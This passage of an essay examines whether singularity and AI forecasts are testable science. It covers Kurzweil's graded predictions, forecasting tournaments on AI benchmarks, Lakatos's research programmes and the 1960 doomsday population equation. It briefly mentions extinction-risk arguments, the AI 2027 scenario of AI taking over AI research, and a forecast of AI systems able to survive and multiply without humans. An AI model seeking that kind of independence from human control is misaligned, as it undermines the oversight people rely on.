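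Nordmann contrasts this with the response to global warming. When people heard that the Netherlands would be submerged within decades if the trend continued, they asked whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, rather than composing an ethics of underwater life. Both questions are about the present, and he wants people to ask them first about human enhancement too. He also accuses enthusiasts of confusing what the laws of nature permit (physical possibility) with what people can build (technical possibility). Drexler carefully distinguishes the two in his exploratory engineering, but readers who quote his results often confuse them.

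He also criticises a forecast about devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. According to the minutes of a workshop, these devices handled 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a few years later, and at "a similar rate of progress" they might match natural speech by 2020. It isn't clear what rate the writers meant. If the speed had multiplied by 20 every four years, it would have reached that of natural speech, 150 words a minute, by about 2013. If it had risen by the same number of bits each year, it would have reached about 22 letters a minute in 2020, or roughly four words.

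In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was therefore too early, but much less foolish than it seemed to Nordmann, who called such extrapolation "mindless". He had a better argument when he distinguished a brain–machine interface from a machine that reads thoughts. The implants decode the signals with which people try to move their mouths and throats, which can be done without understanding what a thought is.

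Nordmann was less fair to Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could turn out to be false. Nordmann took him to be arguing that because we can't be sure, the chances are equal, and compared this to creationists' demand for equal treatment. Bostrom did say that ruling out human-level AI was at least as unwarranted as assuming it, but he concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which does not require equal chances. Two decades later, AI systems write software for hours unsupervised, so his conclusion looks like reasonable foresight.

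Nordmann also argues that people cannot imagine what improving a human being as a whole would mean, so they treat the person as a technical system and improve one function at a time, such as strength or intelligence. He asks whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, or whether a crowd of them would start beating one another up. This is a good reason to doubt that a person who passes the threshold for one of Bostrom's posthuman capacities has become better, but we can still measure whether the person has passed it.

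Nordmann ultimately objects that ethical concern is scarce, and that speculation about mind-reading draws it away from deep-brain stimulation, which was already altering patients' moods at the flick of a switch. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, repeated the warning against "speculative ethics" for an audience of nanotechnologists. None of this makes a conditional forecast false or untestable, but it gives readers a reason to check whether the forecaster has begun to treat the condition as fact.

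### The charge of pseudoscience

Other critics have been ruder. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* refers to the singularity "cult", and Edge's *The Singularity* says the idea has "the earmarks of an urban legend". Such labels describe the believers, who could be right about the singularity even if they behave like a cult.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* (2011), Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, examines the first chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and deep that it will irreversibly transform human life. Pigliucci replies that, by that definition, we have already been through several. One of Kurzweil's charts of accelerating progress puts the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and rock art on a single line of milestones, and Pigliucci objects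 that the selection is arbitrary. He also doubts that anyone can measure "technological change" on one consistent scale. Microprocessor speed is measurable, but it is only one aspect of technology.

Nordmann's case against acceleration, like Kurzweil's case for it, relies on a list of innovations he chose himself. Nordmann lists what his grandmother saw between the 1880s and the 1960s, including electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, and concludes that he has seen less progress in his own lifetime. One of his readers answered with a list of well over a hundred innovations since 1957.

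Pigliucci's remaining complaints are hard to reconcile. He calls Kurzweil a crank partly because Kurzweil has been "spectacularly" wrong about the future. But predictions that failed were falsifiable, which is what Popper asked for. Pigliucci also offers what he jokingly calls the "Pigliucci paradox". He asks why, if singularities lead to the universe "waking up", as Kurzweil says, one elsewhere has not woken it up already. Here he is appealing to evidence, so he assumes that Kurzweil's claim has observable consequences. He thinks the argument may be decisive, but its force depends on how many civilizations have reached our stage, which nobody knows.

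Several readers told Pigliucci that he had attacked only the weakest version of the singularity idea, accelerating change, and left out the intelligence explosion. He answered that Kurzweil was by far the most visible advocate, and that he could not see how an intelligence explosion could occur without accelerating change. He is right that an explosion would involve accelerating change, but it could start without any earlier acceleration, so faults in Kurzweil's charts would not count against it.

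The investor Marc Andreessen has since made the same charge against arguments that AI will kill everyone. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning, these arguments offer no testable hypotheses and so are closer to religion than to science. As with the singularity, the objection works only against predictions with no date. Anyone alive on 1 January 2041 could refute "AI will kill everyone by 2040", though nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true.

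### Lakatos's question

Falsifiability alone is a poor way to separate science from pseudoscience. Astrologers make refutable predictions every day, while good scientists often keep a theory despite contrary evidence. Imre Lakatos made the second point with the discovery of Neptune, one of Popper's favourite examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos argued that if the astronomers had found no planet where they looked, they would not have given up Newton's theory. They could have blamed the atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet. Every major theory has a "protective belt" of such auxiliary assumptions.

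Lakatos therefore judged a core theory and its changing protective belt together over time, as a research programme. A programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts, some of which researchers then confirm. It is degenerating if its defenders only adjust the belt to fit facts that others have found. Popper had similarly argued that Marxism began as real science and decayed when its followers kept adding assumptions to rescue it from failed predictions.

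The three schools that use the word "singularity" differ in whether they predict new facts. Accelerating change predicts some, such as further falls in the price of computing. But chip engineers with a road map predicted those too, so only forecasts that go beyond the road map can support Kurzweil's general law. The strong horizon claim predicts nothing about later events, so it cannot be a progressive programme.

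The date Good gave for an ultraintelligent machine passed without one, but his mechanism for an intelligence explosion, unlike its rivals, implies that machines should speed up AI progress as they take over more of the research. Researchers can look for that effect well before any explosion. The programme would be degenerating if machines did more and more of the research, progress failed to speed up, and its defenders kept naming one more skill that the machines had to acquire first.

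A degenerating programme can recover, and Lakatos set no deadline for it to do so. His question is therefore more useful for identifying what a forecaster should offer next than for settling whether the forecasts are science.

### Restating the singularity as conjectures

The most organised attempt to answer the charge that these forecasts are not science is *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 Springer volume that grew out of conference sessions in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, recalls that critics were calling singularity claims unsound or pseudoscientific while it was still unclear what the claims were. Amnon Eden and his fellow editors invited both sides to write essays and opponents to reply to them. According to the contents list in *The Singularity Hypothesis*, 17 of the 19 essays after the introduction have at least one reply;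 Roden's "The Disconnection Thesis" is one of the two that do not. The book has a separate part for sceptics, in which Theodore Modis argues that the singularity cannot happen and both Vinge and Kurzweil reply to him.

*About the Volume* states the aim as reformulating the singularity hypothesis as "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture". The introduction only partly achieves this. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe the singularity as an event or phase that will "radically change human civilization" before the middle of the century. This adds the deadline that von Neumann's remark lacked, but there is still no threshold for what counts as radical change.

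Eden later made more progress by dividing the idea into parts. He concludes that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and that the superintelligent beings may be either machines or enhanced humans. He mostly does not say what would count against each part, but we can work it out.

| Conjecture | What would count against it | What a judge would still need |
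|---|---|---|
| A named quantity, such as computations per second per dollar, will grow at an increasing rate | The growth rate stays level or falls | A fixed period, and a reason for choosing that quantity |
| Superintelligent machines will exist by 2050 | None exists on 1 January 2051 | A test for superintelligence |
| Superintelligent enhanced humans will exist by 2050 | None exists on 1 January 2051 | The same test, with a rule about outside help |
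| Machines will become superintelligent before enhanced humans do | Enhanced humans do so first | The same test, but no date |
| Events after the discontinuity are unpredictable | Forecasts made beforehand score well afterwards | A way to tell when the discontinuity has happened |

Three of the five forecasts need a test for superintelligence, and Eden admits that there isn't a good one. He considers a measure by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across many environments. The measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which no general procedure can compute. Eden also describes superintelligence as the level at which IQ and other traditional measures become meaningless. If that were the definition, showing that a machine qualified would get harder as the machine improved.

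The physicist Eric Chaisson offers the most measurable restatement in the book. He uses energy rate density, the power flowing through each kilogram of a system, and argues that it has risen from galaxies through living things to societies and machines. The Sun puts out about 0.0002 watts per kilogram and a human brain uses about 14. According to Eden, Chaisson accepts acceleration and even superintelligence but sees no reason to think the next step more important than earlier ones. Anyone can check his figures, but a 1,500-watt hair dryer that weighs half a kilogram scores about 200 times as high as a brain. Either energy rate density does not track complexity or Chaisson must say which machines count.

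### Acting before anyone can test the claim

Some claims may be true but impossible to test. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is correct, but list conditions that a formal model must meet to be informative about the arguments for it. Each condition makes the model more complicated, so a model simple enough to analyse might leave out what makes the danger real. They raise the possibility that current scientific methods could not detect the risk even if it exists.

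Governments sometimes have to act before scientists can test a forecast. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The precaution is worth paying for if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 5,000. Calling the forecast unscientific does not show that the chance is lower than that, but nobody has shown that it is higher either. The same calculation would justify spending on any untested claim if its author made the disaster large enough, and a rival could claim that the precaution would cause an equally large disaster. To choose between such claims, officials have to examine the premises of each one, some of which can be tested now.

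Eden, who warns against a "policy vacuum", compares AI with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Biologists feared that splicing genes might create deadly pathogens, so they voluntarily paused certain experiments, including some that could have shown whether the fear was justified. The pause did them little harm, and after they resumed under safety guidelines, their work produced the missing evidence.

Popper recommended something close to this. He wanted governments to pursue one specific goal at a time, so that they could notice unintended effects and correct them. That works only if people survive to make the corrections. If the feared outcome is extinction, they would have to learn from something less severe, such as tests on weaker systems.

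## How dated forecasts have turned out

Forecasts whose dates have passed are a test of Deutsch's scepticism. People have checked Ray Kurzweil's forecasts most closely. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, the first two of which have passed.

### One forecaster, five scores

Kurzweil was the first to grade his predictions for 2009. Early in 2010 he said that 89 of the 108 in one of his books were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. John Rennie reported these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* and calculated that they made Kurzweil at least 94% accurate. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (October 2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct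 and 3 wrong, an accuracy of 86% if the first two groups count as correct.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to assess Kurzweil's predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the procedure. Armstrong's team split the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings, which Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* reports as 30% true and 57% false, but this group did not work in random order.

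The lowest figure comes from *Futurist predictions*, in which the software engineer Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found 7% of them correct. One of Kurzweil's admirers had cited the list as evidence of his accuracy.

Much of the disagreement comes from how people interpret everyday words. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counts this as true because people carry phones in their shirt pockets and clip music players to their sleeves. Someone who imagined computers sewn into shirts would count it as false. He also defends the claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009, although he cites a forecast that chips made with one leading stacking method would have only 6% of the market by 2015.

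The score also depends on how one counts the predictions. Separate counts by Kurzweil and Armstrong divided those for 2009 into 108, 147 and 172 parts. One sentence in the book predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and the next predicted that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors marked the first claim false and the second true. Those marks gave Kurzweil 50% on roads, although his only correct prediction was that most local roads would not change.

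Kurzweil complained, fairly, that critics picked out a few failures and ignored the rest. Armstrong's method avoids this problem because the volunteers did not choose which statements to judge, which makes his the most reliable of the five scores. A score of 42% is respectable for such specific claims made ten years ahead, but it is less than half the score Kurzweil gave himself, which suggests that he was not learning much from his mistakes.

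### The forecasts for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 assessors, who made 3,078 judgements. He told them in the instructions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. Slashdot gives the 2019 percentages, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

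| Judgement | Statements about 2009 | Statements about 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Assessors judged Kurzweil's forecasts true or weakly true 42% of the time, but the figure fell to 24% for forecasts made twice as far ahead. All the assessors agreed that five statements were false, mostly ones about virtual reality. For example, Kurzweil had expected an artificial environment of touch to be "widely available and fully convincing". The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

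The wording of the predictions also affected how they were judged. The assessors disagreed most about whether computation was "everywhere" and a student's lack of a computer therefore "rarely an issue". Their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7, close to the maximum of 2, which would occur if half the panel said "true" and half said "false". They were nearly as divided over whether electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks. According to *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, Kurzweil also predicted that most interaction with computers would be through gestures and spoken conversation. That was plainly false in 2019 if a gesture means waving at a machine, but arguably true if swiping a phone screen counts.

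Some of the failed forecasts have since come closer to being true. People now hold spoken conversations with computers, and some have AI companions, which Kurzweil expected people to start having by 2019. He also forecast that most learning would take place through "intelligent, simulated software-based teachers". *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) dismissed this, which was reasonable at the time. Such teachers now exist, but most learning still happens without them, and paper books remain in use, contrary to the same forecast. Computers built from carbon nanotubes and convincing artificial touch have not arrived. His forecasts that most classes and meetings would take place remotely came true for a while in 2020, but because of a pandemic rather than exponential progress in computing.

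Kurzweil's defenders sometimes say that he gets the events right and the dates wrong, which can be tested. Most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029 if he is ten years early, or around 2039 if progress takes twice as long as he thinks. The test is a little too easy, though, because many of the predictions will stay true once they become true, so the score will tend to rise as long as technology keeps improving.

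Kurzweil gave no probabilities. If we treat each statement as a claim of certainty and set aside the undecidable ones, his Brier score is just the share that failed, about 0.52 for 2009 and 0.74 for 2019, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. But someone who did that would have had the list to work from, and thinking of the claims was most of the work. It would have been fairer to ask other people in 1999 how likely they found each of his statements, and nobody seems to have done so. (One reader of Armstrong's results remembered noting agreement and disagreement in the margins of the book while at high school, but was not sure where the book was.)

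Without such a comparison, the record is not enough to determine whether Deutsch is right. It does show that a forecaster who is good at spotting trends in computing can still be wrong about most of the details twenty years ahead.

### When will there be human-level AI?

Earlier forecasts of superhuman machines were fewer and vaguer. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the forecast period does not end for another four years. Even then the result may be unclear, because Vinge gave no test for greater-than-human intelligence and no probability for his forecast.

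A larger sample gives a better idea of how such dates behave. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. They sorted predictions into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, such as "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000"
- scenarios, such as Hanson's claim that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment
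- plans, such as building an AI by scanning a brain and simulating it
- issues and metastatements, such as Deutsch's claim that AI needs a new understanding of epistemology

Only forecasts with a timeline can be proved wrong just because a date has passed. The database had 95 such forecasts for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The forecasts often differed by fifty years or more, even among supposed experts.

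Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test a popular accusation, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's remaining lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of them, or 22%, put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that date, about 17% would have fallen in this ten-year band, so there is little sign of wishful thinking of this particular kind. (It remains possible that people who hope to live to see AI choose earlier dates in general.)

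Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which gives more support to the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. A date in that range is close enough to make the subject seem urgent, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost the same dates, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" meant that it rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, so the comparison was partly between predictions by the same people.

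Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation. The "AGI" category covers people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, which is AI as capable as a human in all areas.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
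| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although some are very small. They may differ because of what they know, or because people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into AGI research. The table measures only how optimistic each group was, so it doesn't show whose forecasts were right.

Research cited by Armstrong and Sotala gives a general reason to distrust all of these dates. It shows that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but someone who predicts the first human-level AI may never get any.

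It is also hard to identify good forecasters in advance. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh compare the researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The Dartmouth researchers were the leading experts and expected significant progress in a single summer. Dreyfus, an outsider who likened AI research to alchemy in 1965, correctly saw that ambiguous language and context would cause trouble for decades. An impartial reader at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth researchers and been misled. But Dreyfus also suggested that digital computers might be near their limit, so a reader who kept trusting him would eventually have been wrong too.

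### The opposite mistake

Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. These included four AI benchmarks, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

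| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four events had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so the superforecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than to four. If the events had been unrelated, the superforecasters' estimates would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

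The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underrate all technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

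A group that took AI more seriously did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They predicted 88% on a test of fixing software faults, where the result was 81%, and 62% on a test of hacking skill, where it was 82%. They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was about $30 billion. They also overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

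Some forecasts still predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, predicted a score of 85% on the same software test by mid-2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best score by then was 74.5%. Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts over eighteen months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted the slowest progress, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

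### Scores for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at the AI-testing organisation METR, published predictions for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that were unusually easy to check. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In August she scored all ten predictions there, with help from two AI models.

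AI had progressed fastest in mathematics. AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad, including the hardest problem, which was her 80% task. Her 20% task was to write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. She judged that AI had managed this "in spirit", though critics doubted that it could explain its results well enough. AI had also finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old might. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding for a hundred guests. Overall, she thought that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

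By early March, she also thought her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete was much too conservative. She had expected the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, but it reached 174 in November.

Cotra warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI. That could explain some of the gap between theorems and weddings. The gap also makes Vinge's window harder to judge, because a judge would have to decide whether an intelligence that surpasses people at one but not the other is greater than human.

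Panels of forecasters again underestimated how fast AI would progress. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. Both groups' median forecasts were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

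The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, was an even bigger surprise. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used it as an example of something nobody could date, because a proof would need a new insight rather than steady work. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 21 people collectively expected a solution in December 2059. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) did better with a broader question, giving a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. That forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, but it gave little indication that a solution was so close.

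### From next year to 2050

So far, there is little evidence that people who were right about last year's benchmarks can be trusted about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

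People can agree about what AI will do next year and disagree about what it will lead to. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to score 80% on a programming test. One thinks that such a system could soon run a laboratory, and the other thinks that it would still need decades of work on robots, judgement and reliability. If AI scores 80%, both forecasts were right, and the result doesn't settle their disagreement. Questions about the link between test scores and wider effects would be more useful, but forecasters have found them hard. Cleo Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that people who predicted AI's capabilities well did much worse on politics and culture, which will increasingly shape what happens.

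Forecasts of rare events are also hard to compare. Cotra gave a 2.5% chance that by the end of 2026 there would be AI systems able to survive and multiply indefinitely if all humans died, which comes close to Roden's idea of disconnection. If this does not happen, her Brier score on the question will be about 0.0006. A forecast of 0.1% would score 0.000001 and a forecast of 10% would score 0.01, so all three would be close to 0, the best possible score. An event with a 2.5% chance is expected to happen only once in forty such forecasts, so it would take a great many of them to show whose figure was best.

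A forecaster who gets many details wrong may still be right about the main claim. The panel rejected two-thirds of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, but his central forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, now looks much less eccentric than it did in 1999. However, the experts surveyed in 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and superforecasters gave 2047. Both estimates assume that this will happen this century.

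Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does not, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.008, which will hardly separate the two groups. If he does, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, very poor for both.

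## Do growth curves show a singularity coming?

A forecaster can fit a curve to centuries of data and extend it instead of asking people for a date. World population and economic output have both grown faster and faster for most of recorded history. Whether this growth points to a singularity depends on the type of curve, because only some accelerating curves reach infinity on a definite date.

### Why some curves reach infinity

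Exponential growth never reaches infinity, because every doubling takes equally long. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate doubles whenever the quantity does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 50 years, the second takes 25 and the third 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. The equation is dN/dt = N²/C, and its solution is N = C/(T − t), where N is the quantity, C is a constant and T is the date of the finite-time singularity.

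*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) distinguishes hyperbolic from exponential growth by plotting 1/N against time, where N is the growing quantity. If N grows hyperbolically, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at T, the date of the singularity. If N grows exponentially, 1/N falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero.

The formula reaches infinity at some date if the growth rate rises as any positive power of size, not just in proportion to it. If the effect is weak, that date can be thousands of years away.

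### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a hyperbola. Their explanation was that people can communicate, and so can form coalitions against nature. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, which slows population growth, but a larger human population may be better at keeping its members alive.

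For 1960, the time remaining is 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99 this is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion. The same calculation for later years gives:

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion | 8% too low |
| 2000 | 6.89 billion | 6.17 billion | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.89 billion | 3.4 times too high |

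Writers date the failure anywhere from the 1960s to 2000, partly because they measure different things. The formula implies a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the predicted singularity. In 1970 that was 1.7%, and the real population was growing by about 2%. By 1980 the implied rate had risen to 2.1%, but the real rate had dropped to about 1.8%. So real growth fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s, which fits the late-1970s divergence reported in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025). *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to the 1960s.

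Total population took much longer to show the change because it had started above the curve. In 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled a note in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* reports that population was ahead of the formula even in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the formula's failure about twenty years late.

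*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put the population at around 8.3 billion when the day came, and many governments were worrying about low birth rates. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. He also pointed out that the 1960 paper gives the date a margin of plus or minus five and a half years.

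That margin runs from mid-2021 to mid-2032, but the formula fails even at the latest date. If we move the singularity to mid-2032 and leave the rest of the formula alone, it gives about 33 billion people for November 2026. The margin reflects how widely past estimates scattered around the curve, but not the chance that the world would stop following the curve, which is what happened. Just before the pattern ended, the three authors calculated that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years and that they could predict it to within about 10.

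### Did they mean it?

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity. But he defended the article in letters to *Science* without admitting to a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and would have known not to give the trick away. His papers show that an early draft had people "choke" to death, which he and his coauthors changed to the funnier "squeezed". He also took someone else's joke seriously. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was a joke.

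*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) responds to an essay by Javier Birchenall in *Science* that, in Rocha's view, judged the equation too much as a forecast. Rocha had discussed the original paper with von Foerster and remembers two serious purposes behind its humour. Von Foerster wanted to show that extending a fixed model of a system that can adapt is hopeless, and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did.

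The paper's subtitle, quoted in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), supports Rocha. It predicts an infinite population only on the assumption that growth continues in the pattern of the previous two thousand years, but growth has not followed that pattern. Read that way, the paper was not wrong, but its prediction is almost uninformative because it follows from the formula alone.

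The authors did make a bolder claim, that technology would go on feeding everybody for at least three more generations. So far this has held up fairly well, although hundreds of millions of people still go hungry. They also said that leaving the curve would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, reports that yearly births have since dropped from 32 to 16 per thousand people, and the average number of children per woman from five to 2.2. Cohen complains that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the complaint is unfair to the paper, whose last page is almost entirely about it.

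### The moving date

Others have refitted the curve and found later dates. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted both population and economic data to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. In practice they expected a smooth transition, which they thought might already have begun. Yakovenko points out that when they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population alone, the best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three are close to 1, the exponent of a simple hyperbola, so a forecaster could have picked any of these dates and still fitted the data reasonably well.

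Yakovenko finds that the hyperbola fits only the years from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, growth followed a slower curve that would have reached infinity in 3130, and he attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. After 2000, the graph of 1/N bends away from zero. He therefore predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then decline, rather than reach a singularity. If there are 8.3 billion people now, the population has already passed that peak, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' count. Hart cites a peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of the century as the best current estimate.

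### Kurzweil's 2045

Kurzweil dated the singularity by choosing a threshold on a curve of computing growth that never reaches infinity. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second, and that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If people then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, the machines added in one year would have a billion times the power of all human brains in 2005. Kurzweil chose this level as his threshold and set the date at 2045.

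Kurzweil's date of 2045 is when his growth curve crosses a threshold of a billion times human capacity, and the curve does not change shape there. If computing per dollar doubled every year, a threshold of a million would give 2035 and a threshold of a trillion would give 2055. Kurzweil thinks the doubling time is shrinking, but even his "double exponential" is finite at every date. A threshold can be useful without a kink in the curve, as a legal driving age is, but the choice of a billion needs some justification. The main one seems to be that the number is so large that it is hard to dispute.

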